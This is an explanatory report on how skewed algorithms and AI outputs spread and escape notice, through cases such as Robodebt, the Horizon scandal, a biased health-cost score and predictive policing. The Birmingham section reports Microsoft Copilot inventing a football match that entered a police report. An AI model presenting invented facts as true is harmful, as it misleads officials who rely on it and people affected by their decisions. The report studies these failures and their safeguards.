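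Excessive trust in a system can explain such failures, but an organisation may also avoid looking for errors to save money or protect its reputation. An organisation that simply trusted its system too much should start checking it after a credible warning, so one that carries on as before probably has another motive. However, people who sincerely believe in a system sometimes dismiss warnings too.

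### A health score that measured spending

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex illnesses. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that places are limited, so health systems use risk scores to decide who needs one most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used commercial algorithm at one academic hospital. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

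Suppose two patients are equally ill. One sees her doctors regularly and costs $10,000 a year. The other finds it harder to get care and costs $8,000. If the threshold is $9,000, only the first gets a place. If costs rise in proportion to illness, the second has to be 25 per cent more ill than the first to get the same score.

The algorithm did not use race, but Black patients at the hospital cost less than equally ill White patients, partly because they had less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

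These figures come from a simulation, not from a hospital that changed its programme. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients on either side were equally ill.

Nobody at the hospital is known to have raised the problem before the study. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the model predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, so an accuracy check would have found nothing wrong. Patients were also in no position to complain about missing a place in a programme they had never heard of.

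Doctors had the best chance of noticing the bias, since they knew the patients and could recommend some who scored below the automatic threshold. Obermeyer and colleagues found that doctors' choices corrected only a small part of it. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect a lack of treatment, though this is conjecture, since nobody interviewed them. Doctors also see patients one at a time, and a low score for one sick patient looks like an ordinary mistake.

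The researchers could detect the skew because the hospital had test results and diagnoses even for patients who did not get a place. A lender has no such records for the applicants it rejects.

Trust explains part of this case, but so does convenience, because insurance claims already record costs in a standard form. Health systems also hope these programmes will save money, so they have good reason to predict who will be expensive. The mistake was to treat that prediction as a measure of who was ill. When the researchers reported the bias, the manufacturer found it in its own national data too, and worked with them on a version that combined cost with a measure of health and reduced the bias by 84 per cent. The manufacturer's response suggests that it had not known about the problem and had no strong reason to hide it.

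### Robodebt's false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a calculation simple enough to do by hand. Welfare recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit depended on that fortnight's earnings, but the tax office held only a yearly total. The scheme compared the two records. If a recipient did not reply or could not explain a difference, the scheme divided the yearly total equally among the fortnights. Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the inquiry's description of this process.

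Suppose a casual worker earns A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, and claims no benefit. From January to June she has no work, claims benefit and correctly reports no earnings. Averaging divides this A$26,000 by 26 and gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she spent on benefit.

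Suppose, in a simplified version of the real rules, that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. With an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, she would have been entitled to only A$200, so the calculation shows an overpayment of A$400 each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this becomes a debt of A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

The result looks plausible because it would be correct for someone who had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and reported nothing. But for a person who worked only while off benefit, averaging can only overstate her earnings on benefit, so the errors do not cancel out. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the inquiry, explains in Austaxpolicy that the method assumed stable earnings throughout the year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, and especially for students, whose academic year does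 not coincide with the tax year.

Robodebt left recipients to do the slow work of finding out what they had earned in each fortnight, using old payslips or bank statements. In 2016, Parliament also removed an effective six-year limit on recovering such debts, so some people might have needed even older records. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended restoring the limit.

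The government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, an average of A$4,000 each. *Accountability and justice* reports that about 381,000 of them faced demands, often from private debt collectors, to repay almost A$752 million. The government later withdrew the debts and promised refunds. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that, in the class action that followed, the government conceded it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated by averaging. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

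RNZ (2025) reports that repayment and compensation cost A$2.4 billion in total. That figure seems to include cancelled debts that nobody had paid, since the refunds and the two settlements add up to only about A$1.34 billion. RNZ also reports that the inquiry found that the scheme caused multiple suicides.

*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces parts of the inquiry's report, including its verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

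The Robodebt scheme had drawn heavy criticism by the end of 2016, but it continued until November 2019. During that time, the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, rejected income averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each decision could help the person who had appealed, but the scheme kept using the same calculation for everyone else.

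The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, which indicate where warnings were missed or ignored. It recommended publishing important first-tier tribunal decisions, bringing such decisions to senior officials' attention, and giving frontline staff a way to report problems. It also recommended that lawyers finish draft advice within three months or record why they had not, because a department can more easily ignore unwelcome advice if it stays in draft.

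Officials were warned for three years about a calculation that anyone could check by hand, so trust in computers explains little of why Robodebt persisted. The prospect of savings explains more, since the scheme was a budget measure to recover money. In September 2024, a disciplinary inquiry also found that a former head of the department had misrepresented legal advice and delayed telling the minister that averaging was unlawful.

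Some recipients may have paid because they assumed the government's figures were right. Others had no payslips or could not face a dispute. The repayment figures cannot show how many people were in each group.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon is the accounting system that Fujitsu built for the Post Office. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run many of its branches, used it to record sales and balance their accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to cover it. Even if she could not explain the shortfall, she had to declare a balance to keep the branch open. If she signed accounts that she knew did not match the cash, she risked a charge of false accounting as well as theft.

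Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on evidence from Horizon between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the 11 years before. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* gives a similar figure but counts prosecutions. On Mayer Brown's figures, convictions rose from about eight a year to more than 50. The Post Office could have asked whether its subpostmasters had suddenly become so much less honest. But a better accounting system that caught previously undetected thieves would also have increased convictions, so someone who already trusted Horizon could take the rise as proof that the system worked.

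Horizon's errors could cause one-sided harm even if they were not skewed. Suppose the software added £5,000 to a branch's accounts as often as it subtracted £5,000. The errors would cancel out across the network, but the Post Office would prosecute subpostmasters only for shortfalls, so random errors would still lead to false accusations.

Such errors could also be very rare and still cause most serious shortfalls. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software creates a serious false shortfall in one account in 10,000. That makes about 14 false shortfalls a year. If eight subpostmasters a year really do steal, roughly the earlier rate of convictions, the software would have caused 14 of every 22 serious shortfalls, or nearly two-thirds, despite being right 99.99 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why a court needs to know how often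 a shortfall like the one in front of it has an innocent cause, as well as whether the computer usually works.

The law in England and Wales did not encourage people to question computer evidence. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone using such evidence to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament voted to repeal the section in 1999, and since the repeal took effect in 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had said that this arrangement "would work fairly", according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* on Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers.

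There is a case for some presumption that computers work properly. Green (2023) points out in *Computer says guilty* that courts rely on presumptions to keep cases manageable. For example, they assume that a contract is genuine unless somebody shows otherwise. Without a similar rule for computers, the defence in a shoplifting case might demand proof that the shop's till was working, even with no reason to doubt it.

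In principle, a defendant also needs only a little evidence to rebut the presumption. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer evidence is reliable. But the evidence of a fault is often in error logs that belong to the organisation bringing the case. A subpostmaster who asks for the logs has to say what she expects to find, which she usually cannot know until she has seen them. *Briefing presumption that computers are reliable* says the challenge is often insurmountable when a large institution operates the system. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* adds that experts are expensive and lawyers and judges may not understand the technology.

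The Post Office could exploit this difficulty because it investigated the alleged thefts, brought many of the prosecutions itself and claimed to be the victim. Subpostmasters had complained about unexplained shortfalls for years, but the Post Office treated each complaint as a problem with the subpostmaster. In 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had not disclosed bugs he knew about when he gave expert evidence for it. Many people already convicted did not learn of this advice until 2020.

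More than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, which continued to defend its Horizon accounting software. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that software errors could have caused the shortfalls in branch accounts, and compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021 and found serious failures of investigation and disclosure. Parliament passed a law in 2024 that quashed most of the remaining convictions.

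Misplaced trust probably explains the early prosecutions better than the later defence of the system. An investigator in 2001 may well have believed that the new software was right. But by 2013 the Post Office had legal advice that courts had not heard the whole truth, and it protected its finances and reputation by keeping that advice from convicted people. The legal presumption that computers work correctly made it easier for honest prosecutors to leave the software unchecked, and for dishonest ones to withhold evidence of its faults.

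Restoring section 69 might not be enough, because its requirement could be easy to meet. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's assurance that a shop's tills were working properly. A general assurance like that would not reveal an error affecting one account in 10,000. Releasing error logs automatically would help more, if the defence could afford someone to interpret them.

Probable Futures, a research project led from Northumbria University, proposes making the prosecution prove that its computer evidence is reliable. Courts would apply different levels of scrutiny to complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated tools, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. An AI facial recognition system would then need more supporting evidence than a breathalyser, whereas a court may now start by presuming that both work.

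In January 2025, the government opened a 12-week call for evidence on the presumption, as New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025) reported. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* acknowledged that the Horizon scandal had proved the presumption flawed. But the ministry worried that making prosecutors prove that every device works could slow cases down, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. The call for evidence is the latest official step that can be confirmed, and in 2026 it remains unclear what reform, if any, will follow.

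### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on safety at sports grounds, decided that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended this, largely because of disorder when the club played Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. After public criticism, the group met again on 24 October, and the police gave it a longer written report. The report included a false claim from Microsoft Copilot that Maccabi had played West Ham United in November 2023.

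This was a fabrication rather than a skew, and anyone could have exposed it by checking a list of West Ham's matches. But it appeared among other false or exaggerated claims, most of which leaned one way. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, compared the report with evidence from the Dutch police and official Dutch reports.

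| What the police report claimed about Amsterdam | What the Dutch evidence supports |
|---|---|
| The police deployed 5,000 officers | 1,200 officers |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Other people threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver |
| Several officers suffered injuries | One officer with hearing loss |

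Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the police, who too readily accepted information that matched what they already believed about the fans. He attributed only the West Ham match to Copilot. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), MPs report seeing confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. If so, the AI may have contributed to the skew in the police report as well as inventing a match, but the MPs do not say what the officer asked or exactly what Copilot answered.

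The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, because the group made that decision on 16 October, eight days before it received the report. The claims about Amsterdam could have had more influence, because a police letter of 10 October already contained some of them, including the one about people in the river. But the police did not repeat these errors when they briefed the group on 16 October. They also had real intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, so they might have recommended a ban even without any false information.

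On 9 October, the chair of the advisory group wrote to the police that members had challenged the proposal, and asked for a clearer rationale. Before the second meeting, he asked for information robust enough for the group to rely on. Yet the group did not check the answers, and the Home Affairs Committee concluded that such groups are not equipped to challenge the police. The force's officer responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report, and some of its contents never went through the usual checks. The Maccabi supporters had no part in the process. The errors became public when *The Sunday Times* obtained the report and asked the Dutch police about it.

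The force handled later questions badly too. When MPs asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, on 1 December whether the West Ham claim came from AI, he said no and blamed "social media scraping". On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the claim came from a Google search. He corrected this in a letter six days later. The MPs concluded that he had not meant to mislead them, because nobody had told him about Copilot. But others in the force knew by the time of his second appearance.

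In August 2026, the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a member of staff. They allegedly got inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not decided whether any of them has a case to answer. It also described the 24 October report as underpinning the ban. That description fits the group's reconsideration of the ban better than its original decision.

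Whoever copied the invented match out of Copilot may have trusted the AI too much, but that can hardly explain why senior officers accepted it, since they apparently did not know it came from an AI. Like everyone else who read it afterwards, they were trusting the police. They saw the match in a police document, next to genuine intelligence and in support of a recommendation the force had already made.

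## How does a small skew grow when many people share one model or its outputs feed back?

In Birmingham, one invented football match in a police report misled everyone who relied on that report. A skewed AI model can have thousands of users, who may all make errors in the same direction, so the errors do not cancel out. Developers may also train a later version on judgements or records that the model has already influenced, and this feedback can make the errors larger. Simple arithmetic shows the effect of sharing a model, but the evidence on feedback comes mostly from laboratory experiments and simulations.

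### Why averaging doesn't remove a shared skew

Suppose 10,000 people estimate how many days one patient will stay in hospital. Their errors are independent, lean neither way and have a standard deviation of 4 days. The average of their estimates is then typically off by only about 0.04 of a day (4 divided by the square root of 10,000). But if everyone also guesses 0.8 of a day too low, the average is 0.8 too low, however many people take part. For *n* people with a shared bias *b* and independent errors of standard deviation *σ*, the mean squared error of the average is

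*b*² + *σ*²/*n*.

Adding people shrinks only the second term.

The nurse in the earlier example took on a bias of 0.8 days by relying heavily on a program that predicted stays one day too short. If all 10,000 people used that program as she did, each person's typical error would fall from 4 days to about 2, but the typical error of their average would rise from 0.04 days to about 1.8. Averaging would not remove the bias or the program's random error for this patient, because everyone would share both.

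People's errors are rarely independent, because people learn from the same teachers and read the same news. The damage from sharing a model therefore depends on how similar their errors already were.

### One algorithm for many employers

Algorithmic monoculture means many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, note the concern that monoculture could lock some applicants out of a job market altogether.

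Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20 per cent of them. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject any given person is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so probably nobody is shut out. If all five use the same model and threshold, 200 people get no offers and the other 800 get five each. Each employer still wrongly rejects 20 per cent of applicants, so checking employers one at a time would not reveal the difference.

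Suppose the error rate is 30 per cent for one group and 20 per cent for everyone else. Five employers judging independently would all wrongly reject about 0.2 per cent of that group and 0.03 per cent of everyone else. If they shared one model, they would all wrongly reject 30 per cent of that group and 20 per cent of everyone else.

A shared mistake is also harder to discover, because no other employer hires the rejected person and sees how well she works.

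Kleinberg and Raghavan show that sharing an algorithm can hurt employers too. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own recruiters' ranking or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own recruiters would have ranked the candidates independently and might have spotted a good one the algorithm had ranked too low.

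For example, suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, a standard description of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan also use, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. If that factor is 0.5 for recruiters and 0.46 for the slightly more accurate algorithm, a firm can expect to hire someone worth:

| | Rival uses its recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
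|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But if both firms adopt it, each gets 61.8, compared with 62.1 if both keep their recruiters.

The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears if the algorithm's factor falls to 0.44. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on ranking errors, such a harmful algorithm exists for any level of human accuracy, but they do not show that such algorithms are common. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to seriously threaten overall welfare. The case for worrying about the average quality of hires is therefore fairly weak, but there is stronger reason to worry about rejected applicants, because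 an average over firms does not show whether the firms all reject the same people.

### Research teams that share an assistant

Scientists often trust a finding more when several teams reach it separately. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested how much AI agents' conclusions vary when they analyse the same data. The agents completed 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including one on whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Human teams had already disagreed about this, with 20 of 29 finding significant evidence of bias.

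The agents used four language models, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family. Bertran and colleagues gave the agents different personas, from an analyst who thought the hypothesis implausible to one encouraged to try many analyses until something supported it. An AI auditor rejected about a third of the analyses as invalid.

Even the valid analyses produced conflicting results. For example, some estimated that people who watch more television news have political opinions that fit their ideology more closely, while others estimated the opposite. Across the three datasets, agents given the most confirmation-seeking persona supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than those given the most sceptical one. Asking an agent to look for support had a large effect, while telling it that the hypothesis was plausible had only a modest one. The gap narrowed but remained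 after the auditor rejected 57 per cent of the most confirmation-seeking analyses and 21 per cent of the most sceptical ones.

The choice of model mattered too. With the same persona, the models' conclusions differed substantially on two of the three datasets. Teams that share an assistant will not always agree, since repeated runs of one model also varied, but their errors are probably correlated. If the errors of *n* teams have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as informative as that of

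*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent teams. With 20 teams and a correlation of 0.3, that is only about three teams, and adding more could never raise it above 3.3. The figure of 0.3 is invented, because Bertran and colleagues did not measure the correlation.

Their agents worked without human analysts, who might correct some shared errors. But in Anthropic's coin-toss experiment, analysts usually adopted their agent's preference. Using models from different companies should make teams more independent of each other, though Bertran and colleagues warn that language models may share blind spots from their training data.

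### From people to an AI and back to people

Sharing one model spreads its skew to more people without making it larger, but feedback can both spread and enlarge it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, the psychologists Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024) tracked a small bias as it passed from one group of people to an AI, and then to a second group.

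They first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people gave that answer slightly too often. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers. Finally, 50 new people judged faces on their own for a while, and then judged more faces while seeing the AI's answers. For comparison, the researchers ran another version in which people took the AI's place. These are the percentages of sets judged "more sad":

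| | AI in the middle | People in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| AI or second group, after seeing the first group's answers | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| Final group, working alone | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| Final group, seeing the AI's or second group's answers | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The people in the final group always gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying each answer. Their share of "more sad" answers rose from 50.7 per cent in the first of six blocks to 61.4 per cent in the last. People who saw other people's answers showed no significant change.

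The AI exaggerated the bias because its training data was noisy. The first group was right only 63 per cent of the time, so the faces were an unreliable guide to what people would answer. In the extreme case, the answers have nothing to do with the faces and 53 per cent are "more sad". A model that always answers "more sad" then matches 53 per cent of the answers, while one that answers "more sad" at random 53 per cent of the time matches only about 50 per cent. Training for accuracy therefore favours the more biased model. Glickman and Sharot's model called every set "more sad" when they trained it on random answers like these, but its bias stayed at 3 points when they trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias added.

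People's beliefs about the source also mattered. In the last block, 61.4 per cent of judgements were "more sad" when people knew the answers came from an AI, compared with 55.3 per cent when the researchers presented the AI's answers as another person's.

In a separate experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points after they worked with an algorithm that was always correct. An algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points raised people's own estimates by about 2 points. A third algorithm, with errors of the same average size but in both directions, produced no significant bias. This supports the idea, untested in Vicente and Matute's tissue experiments, that people learn an AI's consistent errors but not its random ones.

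The 2-point shift was small compared with the algorithm's 25, though it grew to about 5 in a longer follow-up. People also thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced them about equally.

Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent showed White men. After seeing these pictures, people chose a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent before. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

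### Patrols and crime records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. If officers find more crime wherever they go, the records from those places grow and the software sends them back. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) describes a simulation of this by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, using drug crimes in Oakland, California, and an algorithm published by the company PredPol. (HRDAG is the Human Rights Data Analysis Group.)

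Health surveys suggested that drug use was spread across the city, but police records of drug crimes were concentrated in a few mostly poor, non-White neighbourhoods. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) explains that the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents. In a second simulation, police had an extra 20 per cent chance of discovering more crime in the places they targeted, and the algorithm predicted with steadily higher confidence that most crime was there. Critics questioned the choice of drug crimes, but Isaac replies that the health surveys let the researchers compare the predictions with something other than police records.

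Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the feedback loop using an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for an area, and the colour drawn each day decides where the only officer goes. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of that colour.

Suppose a patrol would find a crime on 10 per cent of visits to one area and 11 per cent of visits to another. The second area has about 52 per cent of the crime (11/21), but in the long run it gets all the patrols, because each crime recorded in an area makes another visit there more likely, which makes another record more likely. If the two areas have equal crime rates, patrols settle at a split that depends on the first few records and on chance.

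Crimes that residents report do not depend on where the officer went, so they dampen the loop. If residents report crime in proportion to how much there is, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives these long-run results:

| Weight on residents' reports | Patrols sent to the area with 52% of the crime |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% |

Even a modest weight on independent reports prevents most of the distortion in this example. But residents may report crime unevenly, and patrols would then follow that skew. PredPol's algorithm is more complicated than an urn model, but in the researchers' simulations it still seemed prone to runaway feedback when residents reported many of the crimes.

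Ensign and colleagues also propose discarding some of the crimes officers discover. If 90 per cent of patrols go to one area, the department would discard 90 per cent of the crimes officers find there and 10 per cent of those found in the other. In the simulations, this brought patrols roughly into line with crime.

A field experiment gave less alarming results than the Oakland simulation, but under different conditions. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers received a patrol map from either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The racial make-up of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between the two. The algorithm used burglaries and car crime, which victims usually report, so the feedback loop in the Oakland simulation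 had little chance to develop. The experiment also showed only that the algorithm added no detectable bias to the analysts' usual practice, which may itself have been biased. According to the AI Incident Database, PredPol's founders conducted this research, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019, the software began predicting two more types of burglary, which changed the map boxes that officers had to patrol. Jabri compared boxes that officers received before the change with similar boxes that the old settings would have produced after it, which officers never saw.

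Sending police to a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, or roughly 30 per cent. For these crimes, patrols lead to fewer records, which should lower the predicted risk and send officers elsewhere. But reports of gunshots, which the software also used, rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes. There were signs that traffic incidents rose too, and the effect on traffic arrests disproportionately affected Black people. The software did not use traffic incidents, but if it had, they could have created a feedback loop like the one in Oakland, because police usually have to be present to record them.

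### When a loop grows and when it fades

Whether a skew grows depends on how much each step multiplies it. In the experiment with faces, the first group's answers were about 3 points too sad and the AI's were about 15 points too sad, so the AI multiplied the bias by five. The final group's answers were about 6 points too sad, so that group took on about 0.4 of the AI's bias. Together, these steps doubled the original bias (5 × 0.4 = 2).

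If the same multipliers applied in every round, the bias would double each time. That could not continue for long, because the bias cannot exceed 50 points. The researchers ran only one round and did not train a second AI on the final group's answers.

A loop fades if the product of its multipliers is less than one. With correct labels and a 3-point bias, the AI reproduced the bias without amplifying it (a multiplier of one), so if people again took on 0.4 of it, 60 per cent would disappear each round. Fresh data also weakens the loop. If only 40 per cent of the next AI's training data came from people the first AI had influenced, and the rest had no bias, the bias would shrink by a fifth each round instead of doubling (2 × 0.4 = 0.8).

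A weather forecast doesn't change the temperature it predicts, so new thermometer readings can expose a forecast that is too cool, even if developers are slow to use them. A lender that rejects an applicant doesn't find out whether that person would have repaid the loan, so it can't check its decision in the same way.

None of these studies followed a real system through several rounds of predictions, decisions and retraining. Jabri measured how patrols changed crime records but not how those records changed later predictions. The evidence on whether predictive policing works is also thin. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies and found only six that met the strictest standard.

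A researcher would need to know what the software predicted, where officers then went and what they recorded there to measure a whole feedback loop. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reports that its journalists could not determine whether officers had spent their free time in the predicted areas, or whether this had led to any particular arrest. The few police departments that answered the question about arrests said either that there had been none as a result or that they could not recall.

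## Which safeguards make people notice a skew, and which do not?

An organisation can try to catch skewed outputs by making each user more careful or by examining thousands of outputs together. Researchers have tested several ways of making users more careful, mostly on errors that an attentive person could have caught. However carefully users look, they can't detect a skew of half a degree, or of a few points on a score, from a single case. Only checks across many cases are likely to detect skews that small.

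### Warnings

Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments with their invented disease, in which the AI mislabelled every image of one kind. In the first, some of the 175 students read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80 per cent were correct, and the rest read neither. In the other two, with 198 and 243 people, the warning was only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of image that the AI mislabelled.

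| | AI on, no warning | AI on, warning | AI off, no warning | AI off, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment ("20% wrong") | 29% | 13% | 19% | 7% |
| Second experiment (general warning) | 30% | 17% | 28% | 14% |
| Third experiment (general warning) | 35% | 32% | 24% | 15% |

Warned people made fewer errors in every comparison, but some of the differences could be due to chance. In the third experiment, warned and unwarned users did not differ significantly, whether the AI was on or off. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning reduced copying after the AI was off. They point out that unwarned users then made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI, while warned users did not. This reasoning is weak because two gaps can be about the same size even if only one is significant.

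A rough average over the three experiments is more convincing, with warnings giving a benefit of about 11 percentage points with the AI on and 12 points afterwards, each with a standard error of about 3. So warnings probably help in this task, but much of the copying remains.

The wording of information about an AI's performance may matter less than Vicente and Matute suggest. Students who read that 80 per cent of the recommendations were correct misclassified 20 per cent of the images with the AI on, a rate not significantly different from that of either other group. Vicente and Matute cite earlier research by Kim and Song in which people accepted fewer recommendations after reading either the AI's accuracy or its error rate.

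By contrast, warnings failed in the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped".

A warning before the task worked for tissue images but not for opinions, most likely because people could check the tissue labels. Someone who distrusts a label can look at the image again and see that most of the cells are light, but a writer who distrusts a suggested sentence about the death penalty has nothing similar to check, and she may already have used the argument in her own text. Timing can't explain the difference, since both warnings came before the task, and neither can vagueness, since the general warning about tissue labels was at least as vague. But no experiment has tried the same warning on both kinds of task, and a checkable task may not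 be enough. Vered and colleagues told participants about an AI's limitations and let them change its answers, but participants still followed its wrong advice.

A warning that names the direction of the bias might better protect opinions, because readers then know which way to correct. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT. All of them disagreed with the view most economists hold, and ChatGPT tried to persuade them of it while staying truthful. It was less persuasive to those who had first read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed.

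The warning therefore affected opinions, but it made people less likely to accept a view that most experts think is correct. Democrats and Republicans also received opposite warnings about the same model, so the warning evidently didn't need to be accurate to work.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A person who sees the AI's answer first may treat it as a starting point and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. An obvious remedy is to make people decide before they see it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this with invented criminal cases.

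In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A supposed AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating agreed with the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Participants rated the probability themselves (high, medium or low) and also confirmed or changed the AI's rating. Half gave their own rating before seeing the AI's, and half gave it afterwards.

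| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement correct when the AI was wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Own judgement correct both times the AI was right | 35% | 63% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's wrong rating | 43% | 34% |

The difference in the top row shows how much the bad advice reduced accuracy. It can't show whether judging first protects people, because those who judged first had not yet seen the AI's rating. The bottom row does test that, but its nine-point difference could easily be due to chance. Once people who had judged first saw the wrong rating, the share who were correct fell from 66 to 43 per cent.

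Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong rating outright. Another 67 chose "medium", halfway between the AI's rating and the witnesses'. That compromise was understandable, since the AI had been right twice, but it was still wrong.

The middle row shows a disadvantage of doing without the advice. If a person's answers to the two cases were independent, 35 per cent correct on both implies about 59 per cent correct on each, and 63 per cent implies about 80 per cent. Seeing the AI's advice first would then have raised accuracy by about 20 points in each of two cases and lowered it by 29 points in the third, a small net gain from an AI that was wrong a third of the time.

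The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and clearer witness statements, and people gave their own judgements on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong in three of the cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had already seen the AI's rating put guilt at 28 on average, compared with 18 for people who had not. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 71 for people who had seen the rating and 80 for people who had not. The effect of good advice was no longer significant.

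Judging first again made no difference to people's final decisions. When they confirmed or changed the AI's wrong ratings, 31 per cent of those who had judged first were correct in all three cases, compared with 30 per cent of the others.

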